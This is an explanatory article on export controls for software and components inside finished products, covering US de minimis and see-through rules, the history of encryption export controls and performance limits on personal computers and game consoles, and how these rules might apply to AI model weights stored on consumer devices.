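# Export controls and AI models embedded in consumer devices

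## How export controls treat software and parts inside a finished product

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical information may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department runs a separate, stricter system for weapons. Under either system, an exporter identifies an item, looks for it on a list, and works out whether the intended buyer may have it.

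Finished products complicate export controls because they contain other items. A phone sold worldwide may contain a file, such as encryption code or the weights of an AI model, that its maker could not lawfully send to some buyers separately. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run the model. Officials then have to choose whether to regulate the phone or the file inside it, and over the past forty years they have chosen differently for different kinds of contents.

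No entry on the US control list currently names model weights. BIS wrote one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but rescinded that rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The older rules for parts and software inside products remain, and any future US control on weights would have to work through them.

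### One chip, step by step

One example is an analog-to-digital converter made in the United States, a chip that turns electrical signals into numbers and is useful in both laboratory instruments and radar.

The maker first asks whether the chip is "subject to the EAR", which means within BIS's jurisdiction. *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, extends that jurisdiction to everything in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries, and to every US-origin item anywhere in the world. The converter is still subject to the EAR after ten years in a Rotterdam warehouse. This means that the remaining steps apply, but it does not by itself create a license requirement.

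The next step is classification, which means finding the entry on the control list that describes the item. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to a BIS brochure for exporters, the first digit gives one of ten categories (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter after it gives a product group. A stands for equipment and components, D for software, and E for technology, meaning technical know-how. A fast converter falls under 3A001, for example, while the know-how for making it has a separate E number. The letter matters because the rules for finished products treat hardware, software and technology differently. The deleted entry for model weights, 4E091, was a technology entry. An item that no entry describes is designated EAR99 and, according to BIS's *Classify your item*, needs no license in most situations.

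The exporter usually classifies the item, and officials never see many of these classifications. The exporter can ask the manufacturer for the classification number, work it out itself, or send BIS a formal request. BIS will classify an item down to the sub-paragraph, but its answer does not determine whether the item is subject to the EAR, and its advice that a license is likely does not oblige it to grant one. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a foreign company that wants to resell the chip must also classify it before reexporting if nobody has given it a reliable classification.

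The number has a list of reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and a country chart shows which reasons require a license for which destination. Our converter might need a license for China but not for Germany. If the chart requires a license, the exporter checks for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. One exception, GBS, covers some items shipped to a listed group of less sensitive countries. The buyer or the intended use can still trigger a license requirement, whatever the chart shows.

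BIS defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so an upload to a foreign server counts. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A company in California that lets a foreign national see controlled technology or source code has also made a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The EAR calls this a "release", and a conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form in which most consumer software ships. A foreign engineer in California may therefore use a program even if the company would need a license to show them its source code.

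Sending a controlled file abroad is not an export if the sender uses strong end-to-end encryption, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store the file in an arms-embargoed country. A license key that lets a user run a program needs the same authorization as the program. BIS exempts keys that unlock dormant functions in an item, but cautions that new features may change the item's classification.

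### The de minimis rule

BIS generally classifies a product as a whole. The training guide *Navigating the ITAR See Through Rule* contrasts this approach with the weapons rules. Once a manufacturer solders a converter chip into an oscilloscope, BIS classifies it under the entry that describes an oscilloscope. If the manufacturer is American, the oscilloscope is of US origin and remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If the manufacturer is foreign, there is a second question of whether US jurisdiction over the chip extends to the oscilloscope.

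Until March 1987, any amount of US content, however small, brought a foreign-made item under the EAR. Allied governments objected strongly, and the Commerce Department introduced thresholds for US content to calm what BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) describes as a major trade dispute. A 1996 revision extended the thresholds to software and technology and introduced the name "de minimis", a Latin term for matters too small to bother with. BIS also acknowledged a commercial reason to keep the rule workable, since a heavier burden gives foreign manufacturers more incentive to "design out" American parts.

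The calculation itself is short, and BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* sets it out:

**US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100**

For most destinations, a foreign-made item falls outside the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which cover embargoed and terrorism-designated countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

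A US part counts as "controlled" only if sending it to the finished product's destination, in the form the manufacturer received it, would require a license. Parts that could go there under the GBS exception don't count, and neither do parts that would need a license only because of who the buyer is. The same product can therefore have a different controlled US share for each destination.

Suppose a Japanese firm builds an oscilloscope that sells for $2,000. It contains the American converter, worth $300, and $100 of ordinary American parts designated EAR99. Suppose the converter needs a license for China and North Korea but not for Germany, and the ordinary parts need one only for North Korea.

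| Destination | US parts that count | US share | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | 0% | 25% | Outside the EAR |
| China | Converter, $300 | 15% | 25% | Outside the EAR |
| North Korea | Converter and ordinary parts, $400 | 20% | 10% | Subject to the EAR |

The Japanese firm may send its oscilloscope to China without US permission, although the American chipmaker would need a license to send the converter there. If the firm cut the oscilloscope's price to $1,000, the converter's share for China would rise to 30% and the oscilloscope would become subject to the EAR, even though the chip had not changed. The test compares monetary values, and the chip's capability matters only in determining whether it is controlled at all.

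A firm whose product crosses the limit does not necessarily need a license, either. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the manufacturer then follows the ordinary steps of classifying the oscilloscope, checking the destination, and looking for an exception. If the oscilloscope needs no license for China, the manufacturer may still ship it there.

Values must reflect fair market prices. If a supplier sells to its own subsidiary at a discount, the subsidiary must use the price an unrelated customer would pay. A maker of foreign software may count estimated future sales as well as orders in hand, which raises the total value and lowers the American share. The part must also be "incorporated", meaning that it is essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in the sale, and reexported with the product. Technology and source code that a firm used only to design or produce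 a product do not count as incorporated in it.

The de minimis rule can exempt only foreign-made products. A US-origin item remains subject to the EAR regardless of its price or how many borders it crosses. If someone removes the converter from the oscilloscope and sells it separately, it is again treated as a US-origin chip. A Japanese oscilloscope that passes through a warehouse in Texas is also subject to the EAR while it is there.

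For some contents BIS allows no threshold at all, so that any amount is enough. The main cases are:

- encryption technology inside foreign encryption technology, and certain jet-engine technology;
- parts on BIS's own lists of military and spacecraft items, when the finished product is bound for a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China;
- foreign military goods that contain certain listed US components, among them some cameras;
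- some high-performance computers and chipmaking machines that contain controlled US chips, for specified destinations.

Encryption hardware and software can benefit from the thresholds, but only after meeting additional conditions. These conditions are part of the lighter treatment that mass-market encryption has received for years.

### Why software gets less shelter than hardware

The de minimis rule recognizes four combinations: US goods inside foreign goods, US software "bundled" with foreign goods, US software inside foreign software, and US technology mixed into foreign technology. None covers technology inside goods. This omission hardly matters for a chip or a printer driver, but it matters more for a file that regulators have classed as technology and a manufacturer has stored on a phone.

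Since 2008, manufacturers have counted the value of bundled software together with that of the hardware. Before then, they had to calculate the shares of hardware and software separately, which was a poor fit for products that need software to work. BIS gave the example of a printer driver, which comes with the printer and is configured for it but runs on the computer.

But BIS confined this to software with the lightest controls, namely EAR99 software and software controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. It explained that some software controlled for national security or non-proliferation reasons can enhance equipment controlled for the same reasons. The manufacturer must assess any other program by itself, separately from the device. So if a foreign-made phone carries a US program under a national security control, the program's low value relative to the phone does not exempt it from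 US controls. The converter in the oscilloscope benefits from the 25% limit but such a program does not, even where both carry the same kind of control.

BIS treats upgrades, and copies for additional users, as separate exports of the software. A program included in a product when it is sold may count as bundled, but a new version downloaded later is exported on its own, and US-origin software exported on its own has no de minimis exclusion.

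A firm that wants to rely on the thresholds for foreign technology mixed with US technology must first send BIS a one-time report and wait thirty days. BIS dropped this requirement for software in 2008 because it was satisfied that companies were doing the calculations correctly. It kept the requirement for technology because it had received too few reports to judge whether companies were doing the same, and because the scope and value of technology are harder to calculate.

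### Parts that never disappear, and products with nothing American in them

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control a listed part inside any product, whatever percentage of the product it makes up. Exporters call this the see-through rule, a name the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls described as a "colloquial phrase" in October 2020 guidance. The guidance stressed that ITAR controls do not "disappear" when a defense article goes into something else, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). The rule covers software as well as components, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Defense Services Performed by U.S. Persons Abroad*. Under the State Department's *Jurisdictional Policy Document*, an item's status is fixed at manufacture and lasts through any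 later use, civil or military, unless the department formally determines otherwise.

The rationale is that somebody could buy the finished product, take it apart and keep the sensitive piece. But one small part can subject an otherwise civilian product to weapons rules on every resale. The State Department has made some exceptions, including for spacecraft.

BIS borrows the approach for the items that worry it most, as the no-threshold list shows. The November 2026 rule went further in one respect. It requires a license for advanced AI chips when the exporter knows that they will serve a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Reexporters need a license even if a foreign-made server contains only a small share of American content. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote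 Access* (2026) calls the result effectively a "see-through" provision.

Foreign direct product rules cover products with no American content, based on how they were made. If a foundry in Taiwan makes a chip with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is the product of such technology, the chip can be subject to the EAR even if no part of it has ever been in the United States. Each rule covers certain products going to certain destinations or buyers. BIS had eleven of these rules in August 2026, aimed at Russia, Iran, Chinese supercomputers and certain blacklisted companies, among others. The rule for advanced computing chips applies to any destination, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule kept that scope. Another rule covered model weights produced abroad with controlled chips, but it depended on an entry that BIS has since deleted.

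An oscilloscope with a 0% American share can be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule even if the de minimis rule doesn't cover it. A manufacturer therefore has to check both rules.

### Published software and technology

The broadest exclusion from the EAR covers published information. Unclassified software or technology is "published", and so not subject to the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS lists the usual ways of doing this, including libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy, and websites open to the public. Research results that scientists intend to publish are also excluded, but a company's results become subject to the EAR again if it decides to keep them proprietary.

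Export controls still apply to two kinds of files after publication: certain encryption software, unless its source code is public and meets further conditions, and code ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. BIS already regulates some files that anyone can download, but it has had to write each exception into the rule.

The exclusion for published material requires that people be free to pass the material on, so wide sale alone is not enough. Suppose a company sells a hundred million phones, each storing the same proprietary file, under terms that forbid anyone to copy the file out. On the plain wording, that file is not published. If the company posts the same file on an open website for anyone to download and share, the file is published. Hardware has no similar exclusion, so a chip on sale in every electronics shop is still subject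 to the EAR.

### Rules beyond the United States

A product outside the EAR may still need a license from another government. The Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items since 1996. Its members are about forty states, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, but not China. They agree on control lists by consensus, but the lists have no legal force until each government writes them into its own law, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Much of the American list comes from Wassenaar. Where BIS acts alone, suppliers in other countries remain free to sell. The Wassenaar lists exempt much of the software that the public can buy at retail and install without help, with encryption as the main exception.

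The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation makes the agreed lists directly binding in every member state, while national authorities issue the licenses. Its treatment of parts differs from that of both American regimes. A controlled component can bring an otherwise uncontrolled product under control if it is the product's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. Officials judge this by weighing quantity, value and technological know-how, whereas BIS uses a formula. The Union also claims no general authority over its goods after export, so it has had less need for an American-style threshold for foreign products.

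### The AI terms

A model's weights are a file of numbers, often several billion of them. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone, computer or other product, with its weights stored there. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user receives only answers.

Two techniques make models small enough for devices. Quantization stores each number at lower precision. A model with three billion weights takes about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Distillation trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A quantized file is a less precise copy of the original, so it is fairly easy to say what it contains. A distilled model holds none of the larger model's numbers, although much of its ability comes from that model. Rules that count the controlled content inside a product therefore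 find little to count in a distilled model. A rule based on how a product was made could cover it, if regulators wrote the rule that way.

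## Encryption in browsers, phones and operating systems

Encryption has been controlled inside consumer products for longer than any other software. US officials regulated it as a munition until 1996, and for most of the 1990s they let companies sell ordinary foreign customers only versions that a determined attacker could break. In 2000 they stopped limiting the strength of retail encryption and began to regulate mainly who buys it and how companies sell it. Apple would have needed a State Department license to ship the encryption in today's iPhone to Germany in 1995.

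### A munition that anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are harder to guess because each added bit doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Until late 1996, encryption software was on the US Munitions List along with tanks and missiles, and the State Department licensed its export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

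In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program by the American engineer Philip Zimmermann, to Usenet, a system of discussion groups on computers in many countries. Federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for three years. The maximum sentence for unlicensed export was 51 months in prison, according to Arthur, a correspondent for *The Independent*. In January 1996, when PGP was already available all over the world, the prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. His lawyer maintained that Zimmermann had only given the program to friends, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. The prosecutor William Keane warned that the law had not changed, and that anyone planning to offer encryption over the internet had "better check with the State Department first".

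The case also left open the main legal question, whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained about this in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*, and critics quoted there pointed out that the law let anyone ship the same code abroad on paper. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported the source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Under BIS rules, a printed book of encryption source code is still not subject to the EAR, while the same code on a disk may be.

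Companies with products to sell could not take Zimmermann's risks. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the time, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and offered a 40-bit version abroad. The weaker encryption became known as "export-grade". Garfinkel reported in *Netscape security encryption is cracked* that Damien Doligez of the French national computer science institute, now called Inria, broke an export-grade session in August 1995 with 120 computers, two of them supercomputers. The work took eight days, and another group had cracked the same message two hours earlier. Doligez stressed that he had broken only one session and that the next would take another eight days. Breaking the 128-bit version by the same method would have meant searching 2⁸⁸ (a 27-digit number) times as many keys.

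Netscape's export copies also contained the 128-bit code, but a setting kept it switched off. From 1997 the government allowed the browser to switch it on for connections to approved banks. An add-on called Fortify soon switched it on for every connection.

### The move to Commerce, and two lawsuits

President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996, effective December 30. The EAR exclude published software, so anyone could otherwise have freed an encryption program from control by posting it online. Clinton argued that encryption software differs from other software. BIS's *Encryption items* still repeats his reasoning that the government controls it "because of this functional capacity to encrypt information", whatever ideas the code may also convey. Officials therefore withheld the usual exclusions. As late as 2001, controlled encryption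 software stayed subject to the EAR even when it was publicly available, and no de minimis threshold applied to it without written permission (Code of Federal Regulations, *Items subject to the EAR*, 2001).

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government may not require permission before publication. A federal judge in San Francisco agreed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

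Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but would need a license for an electronic copy containing the same code. He lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate code for what it does if it can show that the regulation serves a real interest. It sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider under the new export rules.

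Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a license to post encryption source code, so the question remains open for anyone who makes the same argument about model weights.

### The retreat of 2000

Under the rule of January 14, 2000, a company could export encryption of any key length to almost any private customer after a single technical review. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. The main exception was the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. People could post source code publicly if they notified the government. The rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2000) mentions law enforcement, privacy, electronic commerce and new sales opportunities for American companies. The rule also adopted the Cryptography Note, a change agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement that is the basis of today's treatment of consumer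 products.

Further changes followed, most of them removing paperwork:

- In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, dropped a thirty-day waiting period for some destinations and let exporters classify some products themselves.
- In June 2002 qualifying encryption products received the standard 25% de minimis treatment, according to the Federal Register (2002).
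- In 2010 companies gained the right to export less sensitive products as soon as they had registered online, and an annual list of products replaced twice-yearly sales reports, according to BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010).
- In 2016 BIS dropped the registration. In 2021 it dropped the annual report for most finished mass-market products and the notice for most public source code.

Companies therefore waited more than twenty years after the decision to stop limiting key lengths for the lightest version of the rules.

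### The mass-market test

ECCN 5A002 covers controlled encryption hardware, and 5D002 covers the related software. These entries include computers and communications products that encrypt data to keep it confidential, using a symmetric key longer than 56 bits or an RSA key longer than 512 bits. Practically every phone, laptop and browser uses longer keys than these. The entries don't cover some uses of encryption, including authentication, copy protection, bank payments and short-range wireless links that follow published standards.

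The Cryptography Note then takes most consumer products back out. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, a control list that follows the Wassenaar wording, sets out the conditions:

- the public can buy the product from stock at retail, without restriction, in a shop or by mail, phone or internet;
- the user cannot easily change how the encryption works;
- the user can install the product without substantial help from the supplier;
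- the exporter will give the authorities the details if they ask.

The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. BIS's *Mass market* lists other factors that officials consider, such as the quantity sold, the skill needed to use the product and the typical customer. A product sold only to businesses can still qualify. A component, such as a chip, can also qualify if it is the same one that the factory installs in a mass-market product, its main function is not security, and it does not add to or change the product's encryption.

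None of these conditions concerns encryption strength, so a messaging app with 256-bit keys can meet them as easily as one with 64-bit keys. BIS says some controlled items change category "based on the way they are sold".

A product that passes moves from 5A002 to 5A992.c, or from 5D002 to 5D992.c if it is software. It is then no longer subject to national security or encryption controls, only to anti-terrorism controls, which require no license for exports to most countries.

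BIS excludes some products from the test no matter how companies sell them. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* lists these products, which include large network equipment, tools for penetrating networks, digital forensics tools and products customized for governments. They stay in the controlled entries, though License Exception ENC still permits many sales.

ENC sorts products by how much review they need. An exporter may classify ordinary products itself and ship them immediately. For encryption chips, code libraries and products with unusual algorithms, it must send BIS a classification request and may ship after thirty days if BIS has not objected. The same wait applies to the most sensitive group, which includes large network equipment. ENC does not cover sales of most items in this group to government customers outside a list of mostly allied countries. Each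 request also goes to a reviewer at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters at Fort Meade. ENC never covers shipments to embargoed and terrorism-designated countries.

When encryption is only a side feature of a product, BIS considers how the component that provides it would be classified on its own. One of BIS's examples is a car whose only strong encryption comes from a built-in mobile phone. The car would fall under 5A002 only if the phone, sold separately, would be a controlled item. Since the phone is a mass-market product, the car stays outside the entry. Under the State Department's see-through rule, by contrast, a component on the US Munitions List generally remains controlled after it is built into a larger product.

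### One phone and one messaging app

Apple's published classifications list the iPhone under 5A992.c, and the iOS operating system, the Safari browser and the FaceTime calling app under 5D992.c. AirPods and the GarageBand music program are EAR99. Apple describes all its products as mass-market items, so an iPhone can be shipped to a shop in Brazil or China without a license.

An iPhone is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. Apple bars unlicensed sales to North Korea and to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special authorization to receive US items. Some Apple products may go to Iran, Cuba and Syria under permissions for personal communications.

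Suppose a small company in Norway writes a messaging app and wants to sell it worldwide on Apple's App Store. Apple's *Complying with Encryption Export Regulations* explains that the app is uploaded to a server in the United States, so distributing it outside the United States and Canada is subject to US export law wherever the developer is based. The app encrypts messages with keys longer than 56 bits, so the starting point for classifying it is 5D002.

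What happens next depends on the app's design and its customers:

| Version of the app | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, on sale to the public | Classifies the app itself | 5D992.c, no license for most destinations |
| Same app, free to download | Classifies it once, then publishes it | Outside the EAR |
| The company's own unpublished algorithm, on sale to the public | Requests classification by BIS and waits 30 days | 5D992.c |
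| Customized for a police force outside the allied list | Applies for a license | 5D002 |

A free program can leave the export regulations without the company publishing its source code. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives the example of a free smartphone app, which is no longer subject to the regulations after it has been properly classified once. BIS cautions that using open-source encryption does not have the same effect, because a new program that calls on public code is a new item that its maker has to classify as a whole.

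That BIS page is out of date. It still lists a self-classification report for makers of mass-market apps and an email notice for all public encryption source code. Under the current regulation, the annual self-classification report covers mass-market components, certain extracted software, and products that fail the mass-market test. The email notice applies only to public source code with "non-standard" cryptography. A small developer who reads only the help page may file unnecessary reports.

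Apple checks some of the paperwork before it distributes an app, and so screens far more encryption exports than BIS could examine. It asks for no documents if the app uses only the encryption in Apple's operating system, according to Apple's *Export compliance documentation for encryption*. A developer that adds its own copy of a standard algorithm must upload a French encryption declaration to sell in France. One that uses a proprietary algorithm must also upload BIS's classification.

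Updates rarely require a new classification from BIS. The developer needs one only if it changes the encryption or another feature that affects eligibility for ENC. Bug fixes, new releases and name changes don't require one, and a longer key requires only a short notice.

### Foreign products with American encryption

The mass-market test also affects the de minimis rule, because the rule's thresholds for bundled software apply only to programs with the lightest controls. An American encryption program on a Korean phone qualifies if it is classified under 5D992.c, where anti-terrorism is the only remaining reason for control, but not if it is classified under 5D002.

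For foreign products generally, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* requires controlled American encryption to have gone through the appropriate ENC procedure before the threshold for American content can apply. BIS in effect gives up jurisdiction over encryption in foreign goods once it has had a chance to review it. However, parts from the most sensitive group lose the threshold if the finished product is bound for an embargoed or terrorism-designated country. Public source code that meets BIS's conditions doesn't count toward the American share.

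### Whom BIS has fined

The best-documented penalty concerns Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary in California that makes operating systems for industrial and other embedded devices. The company agreed in October 2014 to pay $750,000. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Wind River Systems, Inc* (2014), it made 55 unlicensed exports between January 2008 and September 2011. Of these, 51, worth about $2.98 million, went to government customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea. The other four, worth $27,759, went to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. Wind River neither admitted nor denied the charges.

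Wind River's software was classified under 5D002, so it was not a mass-market product. The charges depended on who the customers were. In *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014), BIS's enforcement chief, David Mills, reminded companies that rely on license exceptions to check that buyers are eligible. Wind River disclosed the exports to BIS in 2012, and BIS substantially reduced the penalty for that reason. The legal maximum was at least $250,000 per violation, or $13.75 million in total.

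The penalty surprised export lawyers. Goodwin's *Software Companies Now on Notice* (2014) described it as apparently the first for unlicensed encryption software that did not also involve a comprehensively sanctioned country. Export Law Blog mocked rules meant to stop the spread of technology "that every twelve-year-old in Estonia already has". This criticism has some force for the encryption itself, since a Russian ministry could get equally strong code for free, but less for the four sales to organizations on the Entity List, which restricts trade with them whether or not they could get the software elsewhere.

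Other large cases also concerned the destination or the buyer. In 2013 Computerlinks, a distributor in Dubai, agreed to pay $2.8 million over web-monitoring equipment, controlled as an encryption item, that ended up in Syria. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE agreed to combined penalties of $1.19 billion, mainly for sending US equipment to Iran, some of it controlled for encryption reasons, and for obstructing the investigation. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to the Commerce and Treasury Departments over software and services that reached blocked Russian companies and users in Crimea, among others. Although the Microsoft case did not involve encryption controls, it shows that companies can be penalized for supplying even widely sold software to the wrong customer.

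None of these companies was penalized for selling an ordinary encrypted phone or browser to an ordinary buyer. BIS had dropped controls on such sales from its rules, so it had little left to enforce.

### Delay abroad, or weaker security everywhere

Defenders of the 1990s controls can fairly say that they delayed the widespread use of strong encryption abroad. Strong encryption was available there from 1991, but most people use whatever their browser or operating system does by default. For most of the decade, American companies made the leading browsers, and the default for foreigners was 40-bit encryption. An intelligence agency collecting large amounts of traffic would have gained from that, even if careful targets used PGP. The agencies do not publish what they read, so nobody outside them can say how much they gained.

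The delay depended on American firms' dominance of the market, and foreign programmers were already working around it. Eric Young, an Australian who was among those who cracked the 1995 Netscape message, co-wrote a free encryption library with strong keys. It later grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web came to use.

The other reading is that the controls weakened security for everyone, including Americans. Metzger (1995), writing on a security mailing list days after the Netscape break, complained that 99% of the American public was also using the export version. Netscape could offer only that version for download, and the strong one was available only for sale. The 99% is a rough guess, but the effect is plausible, because a company that must keep its strong version from foreigners makes it harder for everyone to get. An earlier message in the same exchange noted that Wells Fargo had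 just begun letting customers manage their accounts through Netscape.

The best evidence for lasting harm came in 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing export-grade encryption. Web servers and browsers had kept the old modes so that they could still communicate with old software. In March, researchers at Inria, Microsoft and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed a flaw they called FREAK, in the protocol software that protects web connections. The attack works as follows:

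1. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, intercepts a browser's request for a normal secure connection and changes it into a request for export-grade encryption.
2. A server that still supports the old mode replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key, which took about seven and a half hours and roughly $100 of rented computing, and can then read or alter the traffic.

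Many servers kept using the same weak key for as long as they ran, so one factored key could open many connections. Scans found that more than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept the old mode. The NSA's public website was vulnerable. Safari, Android's browser and Microsoft's Windows software had the bug until their makers released fixes.

Two months later a team that included some of the same researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on encryption keys. The weakness was in the protocol itself, so correctly written browsers were vulnerable too. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that many servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After one week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. This exposed about 7%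 of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections.

The FREAK and Logjam attacks showed that export-grade modes left serious weaknesses in products used by Americans and foreigners alike. It is unclear how many people were harmed, since an attacker had to be on the victim's network path and successful attacks leave little trace. Software makers share the blame because they could have removed the weak modes at any time after 2000. But they had added those modes to comply with export rules, and once the modes were part of a worldwide standard, changing the rules did not remove them from people's computers.

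## Personal computers and game consoles that outgrew the performance limits

While the US government was giving up its limits on encryption keys, it still required a license to export computers above a set speed to many countries. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, nearly a thousandfold in all. The increases did not always come in time, and in 1999 a new Apple desktop computer exceeded a limit that applied to about fifty countries.

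### How the limit worked

From 1991 until 2006, exporters rated a computer by its "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated the figure from the processors' design, without running any program, so it gave the machine's speed under ideal conditions. A desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip rated about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association.

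In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted the world into four tiers, each with its own limit:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could receive computers of any speed without a license.
- Tier 2, which included South Korea and South Africa, could receive up to 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and 46 other countries, could receive up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
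- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could receive almost no high-performance computers.

Exporters then sent several high-performance computers to China and Russia without licenses, and in November 1997 Congress tightened the system. Anyone shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first, even if the buyer was a civilian. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. To raise the notice level, the president had to send Congress a report justifying the increase, which took effect about 180 days later.

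### Apple's Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999, as the first personal computer to perform more than a billion floating-point operations (calculations with fractional numbers) per second (Apple, 1999). According to TechJunkie, the 450 MHz model's rating of 2,775 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) put it above the notice level.

Apple advertised the Power Mac G4 with a television commercial about the export rules, in which tanks surrounded the computer. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the narrator as saying that the US government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, said that the government prohibited the company from exporting the G4 to more than fifty nations. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still says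 that the Pentagon banned sales.

The actual rule was milder than Apple's advertising suggested. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published four weeks before the G4's launch, let civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a license. For each sale above 2,000 MTOPS, Apple had to submit nearly all the information required for a license application, wait for objections, and report again after shipping. Only military buyers needed a license from the start. Apple advertised the G4 as a weapon, but the Commerce Department listed it as a civilian item.

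A company that sells computers through shops cannot file a government form for every customer, so the notice requirement had much the same effect on a mass-market product as a ban. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) excerpts an Associated Press report that Apple was unable to market the G4 in more than fifty countries until the rules changed in January.

In October 1999 David Moody, an Apple marketing executive, was pessimistic about a quick solution. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that Apple would have to lobby President Clinton, who would then have to persuade the Senate. But the government had decided to raise the notice level before the G4 went on sale, and the increase was already in its waiting period. Clinton had sent Congress the required report in July, and the bureau's rule set January 23, 2000 as the date when the level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. On that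 day the G4 fell below it.

The bureau chose 6,500 MTOPS because it considered computers at or below that speed too widely available to control. The margin was small, since Intel expected to release chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS the following year. When the president announced another round of increases in early 2000, the industry group CCRE complained that the new limits were already too low. The Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers was now 20,000 MTOPS, but a business server with four of Intel's forthcoming Itanium chips would rate 23,731, according to CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*.

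### Sony's PlayStation 2

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on March 4, 2000, and shipped 1.4 million consoles in a month. In mid-April Japanese media reported that the government had put it under export controls. Industry sources told the Kyodo news agency that the console and its eight-megabyte memory card were now "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons", because their components could be used in devices such as missile guidance systems. Widescreen Review carried Kyodo's account, which described the PlayStation 2 as the first game console to face controls under Japan's foreign trade law. A Trade Ministry official confirmed that the controls dated from March.

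Hong (2000) gave a second explanation for the controls in the trade publication Game Developer. The ministry, Hong reported, first acted because of the console's encryption and added its concern about weapons in April. The encryption explanation fits the memory card better, since a card that stores saved games cannot guide a weapon.
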